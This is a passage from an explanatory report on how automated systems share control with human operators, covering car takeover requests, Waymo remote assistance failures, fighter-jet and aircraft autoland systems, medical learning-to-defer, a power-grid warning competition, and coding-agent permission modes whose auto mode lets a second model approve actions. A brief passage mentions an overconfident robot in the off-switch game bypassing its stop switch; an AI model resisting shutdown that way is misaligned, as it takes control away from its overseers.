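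A system's limits can also be adjustable without the system being able to change them on its own. In gated exploration, the robot needs a human's permission to add a level to its profile, so the operator can consider the request in advance instead of in the second before a collision. Advance permission could also cover urgent decisions. For example, a pilot could authorise the computer before takeoff to decide close to V1, which would give the computer authority at the critical moment under a rule the pilot had approved. However, operators who receive too many requests may approve them without much thought, and a permission may outlast the conditions that justified it.

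In a competence-aware system or Flip-Team, the meta level predicts overrides and plans around them. An override outside the meta level, such as a button that cuts power to the motors, works whatever the system calculates. A separate circuit also removes the option of bypassing the switch, which is what makes the overconfident robot in the off-switch game dangerous.

A stop button is useless to an operator who has not noticed the danger, and stopping can itself be dangerous. For example, an aircraft that loses an engine after passing V1, the speed beyond which it can no longer safely abort takeoff, needs its remaining engines. The override may therefore have to start a fallback that can make some decisions itself, instead of simply cutting the power. The designer must also decide who can use the override. Milli and colleagues say that a car should obey an owner who takes over because it is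 going too fast in the snow, but not a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

These safeguards do not help an operator who has no time to respond. The machine then needs some authority to act, but the designer can restrict it to one action in defined conditions and have it return control afterwards. Automatic recovery systems for combat aircraft come close to this. They warn the pilot of an impending collision with the ground and take over only if the pilot does not react.

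## Examples in cars and aircraft

Most systems now on the road or in the air change the cooperation level in response to a fixed trigger. Few, if any, are known to compare the expected cost of every level, as a competence-aware system does, though companies publish little about how their systems decide. The closest example below is an aircraft system that compares several airports, but it is still started by a fixed trigger.

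### Asking the driver to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself at SAE Level 3. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, so it applied mainly to traffic jams. A later version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

The car has to monitor the road and also check that the driver is still available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. When it detects a fault or nears the limit of the conditions it can handle, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. According to the copy of the regulation at MarkLines, an automotive information service, the car must then suspend anything else the driver is doing on its built-in screens. The driver can override the system at any time.

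If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means switching on the hazard lights and slowing to a stop. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal limit for this manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 metres to stop. The system therefore has to detect a situation it cannot handle from more than half a kilometre away, or be able to cope without help until the car has stopped.

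The regulation does not require the car to estimate how much effort a takeover would involve or how well the driver has responded before. A driver who has missed the last three demands gets the same ten seconds to respond as one who has answered them all.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes systems that rely on a "fallback user", who takes over on request, from systems that must manage without one under the new rules. A system with a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the system must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

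Measured takeover times depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the request. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, but in many of those studies drivers faced an obvious hazard and had little time. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people could take over when they felt ready, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Ten seconds is therefore ample for the average driver in an emergency, but too short for the slowest driver when nothing seems urgent. Timing usually stops when the driver touches the controls, so neither figure measures how long drivers took to understand the traffic.

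### Giving up control just before impact

Level 2 driver assistance systems do not guarantee drivers time to take over, because drivers are supposed to be supervising the whole time. In June 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published findings on 16 crashes in which Tesla cars using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles or other vehicles at the scene of an incident. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

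A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over can do nothing useful in less than one second. In practice, the system gave the driver control only once the crash was unavoidable. NHTSA also found that, in crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for about eight seconds on average. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

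A system may switch off just before a crash because its sensors have finally detected something it cannot handle, so the late disengagement does not show that Tesla wanted to keep Autopilot out of the crash statistics, as some people concluded. NHTSA's reporting rules also count any crash in which such a system was active within the previous 30 seconds. The finding shows why that window is needed, since a count of only the crashes in which the system was still on at impact would have left out many of these.

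### Testing a strategy on a simulated driver

Designers usually pick triggers by judgement and then test them. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the University of Oldenburg are trying to derive them from a model of the driver. *What Level of Power Should We Give an Automation?*, by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and colleagues, gives the example of a lane-keeping system that turns the wheel against a drifting driver. Pushing too hard may block an evasive manoeuvre, but the driver may not notice a push that is too gentle, for instance in a strong wind. The researchers propose giving the automation a limited set of actions and granting it more power only if no way of using them would keep the car safe.

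Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, tried this on the simple case of one car following another in a single lane. The simulated driver is a program built in ACT-R, a framework that simulates human perception, memory and decisions in steps of 50 milliseconds. The program is too complicated to analyse directly, so a learning algorithm feeds it sequences of distances to the car ahead, records its responses, and builds a much smaller model that behaves similarly. With distance divided into four bands, the smaller model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and band.

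The next step is a game. The driver model, the car ahead and the sensor errors may make any move that their models allow, and a computer searches for a strategy that keeps the follower behind the leader whatever they do. The resulting controller has three modes:

- It leaves the driver's choice of acceleration alone when there is no hazard.
- At low risk it gives a hint, which prompts the driver to check the distance again.
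- At high risk it overrides the driver and brakes.

The controller monitors headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed, and time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speeds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 20, has a headway of one second and a time to collision of three. The paper gives example minimums of 1.5 seconds for headway and 2 seconds for time to collision, so this car's headway is too short but its time to collision is still above the minimum.

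The triggers are still fixed. The method treats safety as a requirement and does not weigh it against the driver's effort, except that the system must not intervene without a hazard. Its advantage is that the designer learns whether the triggers and permitted actions are enough to meet the safety requirement, at least for the driver in the model.

The guarantee covers only the small model, and a real driver may do something that neither it nor ACT-R would produce. The researchers plan to run the controller against the full driver program and feed any failures back into the learning, but they had not yet done so in the case study. The safety condition also only forbids the follower from reaching the leader's position and does not require a comfortable gap.

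In the published sample of a simulation run, the controller should pass on the driver's choice unchanged in three rows, but in two of them the car's acceleration differs from that choice. In one of the two, the driver model's choice is −2 and the car's acceleration is +1. A delay between choosing an acceleration and applying it may explain the differences, but until someone checks this, the sample is poor evidence that the controller does what the strategy prescribes.

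### Robotaxis that ask for advice

A driverless taxi cannot hand control to anyone on board. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to remote staff, but it continues to control the car in the meantime, whether the car is driving or waiting. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the car may ask which lane the cones close. Remote staff can look through the car's outside cameras, rewind the footage and view a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected.

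The company says an assistant can answer a question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path, which the car evaluates and may reject. If the car stops and cannot continue, roadside staff come and drive it away. Otherwise the car does its own steering and braking, so the assistant has less direct control than the operator at the campus crosswalk, who could drive the robot remotely. Tesla, by contrast, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, whose *Remote Back Seat Operators* examined seven companies in 2026, that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

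Waymo does not publish the rule its cars use to decide when to ask a human for help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars get help. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cars weigh the drawbacks of asking or only check their confidence against a threshold.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio works only because the assistants respond to questions and do not watch the cars continuously. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the staff are abroad. This delay, which Markey's office treats as a serious risk, could be one if a car needed advice to avoid an immediate collision, but a car that has already stopped to ask loses far more time if the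 assistant is busy.

The remote assistant can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

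In Austin, the car was acting correctly until it asked a question, and the answer led it to make a mistake. Every company had assured Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office reasonably doubts this after the incident. A car can reject a path that leads into a wall because it can detect the wall. It has much less reason to reject an answer when it asked the question because it could not determine the answer itself.

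### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and described videos of Waymo cars at dead traffic lights. Some cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of an intersection, and drivers had to swerve around them.

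Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), published a few days later, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced this check out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts. This time many cars requested confirmation at once, a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

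According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, some signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation requests.

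A city hearing in March 2026 produced a harsher account. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures, since 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593 stops. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The SFCTA says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 in the area, so the SFCTA probably counted each stop as a separate car.

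The cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

#### Why the requests overwhelmed the staff

The number of staff a fleet needs depends on how often its cars request help, and a single cause affecting many cars can multiply that rate overnight or even within an hour. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send 0.1 requests an hour and that each request takes two minutes to answer. The fleet then sends 100 requests an hour, which create 200 minutes of work and keep about 3 people busy. If every car starts sending six requests an hour, the work rises to 12,000 minutes an hour, enough for 200 people.

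| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour | 0.1 | 6 |
| Requests from 1,000 cars per hour | 100 | 6,000 |
| People kept busy | about 3 | 200 |

A careful manager might employ ten people to answer the cars' requests. That is plenty on an ordinary day, because the cars run into problems independently and their requests are spread out. In the power cut, ten people can answer only 300 requests an hour. If a waiting car stays where it is and a moving car asks for help every ten minutes on average, the number of moving cars falls to 50, which together make 300 requests an hour. The other 950 are standing still, and most of them would have stopped within half an hour.

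The figures are invented, but they illustrate the problem with giving each car its own threshold for asking for confirmation. The threshold may be right on an ordinary day, but in a power cut every request lengthens the wait for hundreds of other cars. A meta level for the whole fleet would let the cars cross more readily on their own as the queue grew. How readily they should do so depends on the risk at the intersection. If the cars could not cross safely without confirmation, the right response would be to take them off the road early.

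A Waymo filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking the region gives cars the information in advance, so fewer of them need to ask for it. This should help in the next power cut, but it will help less when many cars send requests at once for a reason nobody has prepared for.

#### Later incidents

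In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and moved the car (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, this time because of a storm. Several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

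In the same month, cars also failed in the opposite way, by continuing when they should have stopped. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). More remote staff would not help a car that has not recognised a closure, because it would not request help.

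Despite these problems, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026, according to the company's own figures. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes so often that data from earlier miles may not reflect how the current cars perform. The crash figures also leave out incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance, because the car's records show no injury.

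### Pulling up at the last moment

Some fighter aircraft have a system that can take control without the pilot's approval. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. It has two cooperation levels, one in which the pilot flies and one in which the system flies for a few seconds. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear, and can also override the recovery.

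The developers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground. If an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second, a system that acts two seconds early takes control 400 metres higher than necessary, and it would ruin many attack runs that the pilot was about to finish safely. Pilots tend to switch off a system that does this, which leaves them without its protection.

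The rule against nuisance activations also solves the problem of judging the operator's state, which troubled the designs with webcams and brain sensors. Flight tests indicated that a pilot who is aware of the ground will nearly always have started to pull up by about a second and a half before it is too late to avoid a crash. If the system waits beyond that point and the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else, and the system does not need to determine which. It does need an accurate map and a good prediction of how the aircraft will respond. It gives little help on landing, when the pilot flies towards the ground on purpose.

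In 2016 the Air Force released video of a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. The F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet, faster than sound, while the instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Below 9,000 feet, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. By 2021 the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

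This trigger is about as simple as one can be, and it has a better record in real emergencies than any of the systems that weigh consequences, which have rarely been used outside simulators. But its problem is easier, because there is one danger and one response, and at the moment of action almost nothing could be worse than not intervening. Inagaki's computer faces a harder decision near V1, since wrongly aborting a takeoff can itself be a disaster.

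### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved for a light aircraft in 2020, takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding or if the cabin loses pressure and the pilot may be short of oxygen. It chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, weather, remaining fuel and runway length. It then announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, and stops the aircraft on the runway. A pilot who has recovered can switch it off.

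A fixed trigger determines whether the system takes control. The system compares options only after that, so it never compares landing the aircraft itself with leaving the pilot to land it.

Garmin confirmed that its Autoland system first handled a real emergency from start to finish on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated automatically. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

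The automated radio message announced that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system on because the situation was complicated and they wanted to keep their options open. The system had detected low pressure and treated this as a sign of incapacitation. The mistake did no harm in the cockpit because the pilots could cancel the system, but air traffic controllers had only the recorded message to go by and had to plan for an aircraft without a pilot able to fly it.

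## Examples in medicine and power grids

Few records show how Garmin's Autoland and human pilots perform in the same emergencies, so a designer would struggle to work out when Autoland would land an aircraft better than its pilots. Hospitals have better records for this kind of comparison. A breast screening clinic, for example, keeps the X-rays, the radiologists' decisions and the later biopsy results, so a program can learn from the same cases how often it is wrong and how often the radiologists are.

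### Learning to defer

A system that learns to defer uses such records to send each case to whichever is likelier to be right, itself or the clinician. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a way to train the diagnosis and the referral rule together. Let $x$ be a case, $y$ the true diagnosis, $f(x)$ the system's diagnosis and $m$ the clinician's. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it decides alone. The clinician's time costs $c$, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Training then looks for the $f$ and $r$ that minimise

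$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the system's errors on the cases it keeps. The second counts the clinician's errors on referred cases, plus the time they take. The best rule refers a case when the clinician's chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than $c$. This is the act-or-ask rule for a single decision, except that the operator's error rate now depends on the case.

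A plain confidence threshold uses only the system's half of that comparison. Suppose the clinician's time is free and there are two images to read:

| Image | System's chance of being right | Clinician's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 70% |
| Second | 90% | 97% |

With a confidence threshold of 85 per cent, the system sends the first image to the clinician and decides the second itself, which gives an average chance of a right answer of 80 per cent. Sending both images to the clinician raises the average to 83.5 per cent, and having the system decide both raises it to 85. The best arrangement is the reverse of the one the threshold produces. The system decides the first image and the clinician decides the second, for an average of 88.5 per cent. No threshold can produce this arrangement, because the system is more confident about the second image than the first.

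A computer cannot train such a system by reducing a count of errors step by step, because a small change to the system usually changes none of its answers. The computer has to minimise a smoother substitute instead. The "consistent estimators" in the title of Mozannar and Sontag's paper are substitutes that lead to the best rule if there is enough data. In their experiments, one earlier substitute produced a system that never referred an image to the expert. This happened because the system's loss on its training images fell to zero while the expert's stayed the same.

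They also tested their method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. Their simulated expert was right 94 per cent of the time about some kinds and guessed at the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 kinds, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one based on confidence scores. Otherwise, the two methods were about equally accurate. The gain was modest, and the simulated expert's weaknesses were more clearly defined than a real expert's usually are. More recently, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extended the system's choice to include what information the expert receives. Such a system might decide, for example, whether a radiologist sees the software's marks on an image.

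### CoDoC

Hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic system because regulators require it to stay as it is or the manufacturer keeps its workings private. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC to add deferral to such a system from outside (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). The paper's diagnostic models are now old, but it remains a clear test of the idea.

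CoDoC receives only the diagnostic system's confidence score for each image. It learns from the scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses in past cases. Deferring to the clinician changes the result only when the clinician would disagree with the system. It helps when the clinician would catch a cancer the system missed or clear a healthy woman it flagged, and does harm when the clinician would miss a cancer the system found or recall a healthy woman it cleared. CoDoC estimates how common each of these outcomes is at every score, weights missed cancers against false alarms as the hospital chooses, and defers at scores where the benefit outweighs the harm.

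Earlier methods searched directly for the range of scores in which deferring had worked best. With few cancers in the data, many ranges tie for best, and the one chosen may do badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which removes most of the ties. The two approaches gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, and CoDoC did better when data were scarce.

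The main test used the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The baseline was the British standard, in which two people read each examination and a third may settle a disagreement. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
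| Diagnostic system alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduced false positives, readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so radiologists would not have looked at about two thirds of the examinations. The preprint's summary reports a 25 per cent reduction in false positives, but its specificity figures imply about 20 per cent, because the share of healthy women recalled falls from 3.9 to 3.1 per cent.

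In a smaller American test with a different diagnostic system, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7 per cent and raised specificity from 84.5 to 90.9 per cent. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by three points.

Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that pick out people who need a tuberculosis test, using chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC improved the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5 percentage points but did not improve the two best. Even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, it produced almost no improvement for these two. Radiologists were much less accurate than both systems overall, and the confidence score could not be used to identify the cases in which radiologists were more accurate.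 A hospital could run the same check before paying for deferral.

All of these results come from old records. The clinicians gave their opinions without knowing that a program would later choose among them, so the tests cannot show how the clinicians would have worked alongside CoDoC.

### The MASAI trial

The best clinical evidence comes from a simpler arrangement. MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two breast screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that one radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored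 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them.

This is a routing rule with a fixed threshold. Transpara did not estimate how likely a radiologist was to make a mistake. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Radiologists often disagreed with it. They were told to recall women with roughly the top 1 per cent of scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

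| | With AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Readings fell by 44 per cent, almost entirely because only the 7.2 per cent of examinations that scored 10 needed a second reader. The additional cancers were more likely found because readers could see the scores and marks. The routing can hardly explain them, since it removed most second readings, and a second reader tends to find some cancers that the first has missed. The trial compared the whole procedure with standard screening, so it cannot show how much each part contributed.

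The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final result in January 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as it was designed to do, but did not establish a decrease, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

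Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers were presumably early ones that the next screening would have found, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and that the least aggressive kind of early growth did not increase, which offers some reassurance about overdiagnosis. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

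Several Swedish regions have begun to use the method. In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

Even a rule this simple needs maintenance, because the meaning of a score of 10 changes. The manufacturer calibrated Transpara to give that score to about a tenth of examinations, but fewer received it in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent for the version used in the trial. A hospital that installs an update therefore changes which women get a second reader, even if the threshold stays the same.

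### When clinicians change

Learning to defer relies on an estimate of clinicians' errors from when they read every case. Suppose that, on one type of image, the system is right 94 per cent of the time and clinicians were right 96 per cent of the time, so the system refers these images to them. If the clinicians' accuracy then falls to 91 per cent, they make 90 errors in every 1,000 referrals, when the system alone would have made 60. The system keeps referring these images because it still uses the 96 per cent estimate.

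Referral can cause such a change by altering the mix of cases. If 87 per cent of the cancers found in MASAI's AI group scored 10, about one woman in 13 with that score had cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 of the others. A radiologist who knows this will probably look harder at the scans of women who scored 10 and recall those women more readily. MASAI's designers wanted this effect and called it a "beneficial bias".

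Clinicians' skills can also change once AI is in routine use. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The evidence is indirect, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes and these doctors were not seeing only referred patients. In other experiments, readers became much less accurate when the software's suggestion was wrong. This is a particular problem for deferral, which is useful only if the clinician tends to be right when the system is wrong.

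Performance can also improve over time. Among the first 80,000 women in the MASAI trial, screening with AI support found about 20 per cent more cancers than screening without it, and over the whole trial it found 29 per cent more. Among the last 26,000 or so women, it found almost 60 per cent more (94 cancers against 59). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the software and trusted it more, though with so few cancers, chance could also explain the increase.

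The obvious remedy is to keep measuring how clinicians perform on ordinary cases. A hospital could send them a small random sample of the cases that the system would normally keep, which would also give them practice. The drone that judged its operator by each photograph could update its estimate at once, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and by then the clinicians may have changed again.

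### A power grid with an attention budget

Power grid operators have only minutes to act. A line that carries too much current for about 15 minutes disconnects itself, and the current moves to other lines, which may overload in turn until part of the grid loses power. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), Marot, Donnot and colleagues designed a competition around this problem. Each entrant submitted an agent that ran a simulated grid and had to warn the operator in advance if it predicted that it would fail.

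The grid was about a third of a standard test network. The agent could act every five minutes by reconnecting lines, rearranging substations or changing how much each power station produced. A simulated opponent cut one line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A run ended in failure if any customers lost power.

An agent that warned constantly would never miss a failure, so the designers gave the operator an attention budget $\alpha$, which no agent could exceed:

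$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{if the agent sends a warning}\\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t+\mu) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The recovery $\mu$ adds up to 1.5 a day, and the agent needs a budget of at least 1 to send a warning. From a full budget, it can therefore send three in a row before it has to wait 16 hours for the next. The act-or-ask rule puts a fixed penalty on each question, but here the penalty for a warning depends on the remaining budget. A warning sent from a full budget leaves enough for two more, while one sent from a budget of 1 prevents the agent from warning again for 16 hours, so the agent should be more certain that trouble is coming before it sends that one.

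A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Any later and the operator would have no time to study the problem, and any earlier and the warning would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. For a warning $d$ minutes ahead, the score was

$$100\left[1-\left(\frac{35-d}{25}\right)^2\right]\times F,$$

where $F$ was 1 if the agent named the right one of three areas of the grid and about two thirds if it did not. The paper prints this formula without the square, but the scores it reports fit the squared version. A warning 20 minutes ahead therefore earned 64 points for the right area and about 43 for the wrong one. Avoiding a blackout earned 100, and a blackout without a valid warning lost 200. Warnings made up 30 per cent of the final score and the cost of running the grid made up the rest, so an agent had little to gain from causing a blackout it had predicted.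 Marot and colleagues looked for signs of this in the failed runs and found none.

About 100 people took part. The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Score for warnings | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget to warn | 1.5% | 10% |

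The winner searched up to four moves ahead and sent a warning only if it found no way to relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads as they appeared, and used up its budget faster. In one January scenario, it sent its last warning 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and did not have enough budget left to send another.

Half or more of the failures came with a valid warning, but judging by the individual scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area. In the other eight cases, the operator would have started by looking in the wrong part of the grid. Marot and colleagues add that some warnings were well timed by luck, because the agent had run out of budget at the right moment and would probably have sent another warning later if it could.

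No operator took part, and a warning had no effect on the grid, so the competition tested whether an agent can predict its own failure, but not whether a person with half an hour's notice could have prevented the blackout. The budget is also a crude model of attention, because a false alarm uses as much of it as a useful warning, even though, according to the paper, useful warnings build trust and irrelevant ones erode it. AI4REALNET, a more recent European project, is developing AI assistants for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic.

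Marot and colleagues also found that a more capable agent's failures can be harder to warn about. They attached the same simple alarm, which went off when one line was out and another was overloaded, to two agents. One did nothing, and the other used simulation to choose good actions. The alarm gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for the idle agent but only 10 for the capable one. An improved alarm, which simulated the loss of each vulnerable line in advance, raised the figures to 21 and 13. An overload nearly always ends badly if nobody acts, so the idle agent's failures are easy to predict. The capable agent resolves most overloads itself, which makes many of the alarms false and uses up the budget. Its remaining failures tend to be sudden or complicated.

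## Software agents that decide when to ask permission

Coding agents are programs, built on a language model, that edit files, run commands and use online services for a user, who is the operator. Most have no limit on how many questions they can ask in a row, whereas an agent in the power grid competition had to wait after sending three warnings in a row. In their most cautious setting, coding agents ask permission before nearly every action that could change something, and a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of questions a day. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a second model that answers most of these questions for the user.

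### Four ways to share control

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, calls its cooperation levels "permission modes". Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several, of which four matter most here:

| Mode | What the user decides |
|---|---|
| Manual | Whether each edit, command or network request may go ahead |
| Plan | Whether a written plan is acceptable, before the agent edits any code |
| Auto | Very little as a matter of routine, because a second model reviews the actions |
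| Bypass | Almost nothing, because nearly every action runs unchecked |

Plan mode covers only the start of a task. A user who approves a plan also chooses whether to approve each later edit by hand or let auto mode take over.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task or tool. The same model can therefore need permission for every action in one company and for almost none in another. Choosing a mode makes the automation adaptable, since the user makes the change. Auto mode adds an adaptive part, because software decides which actions need a person's approval.

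Anthropic released auto mode as a trial in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most plans in August. By late 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions.

### How auto mode decides

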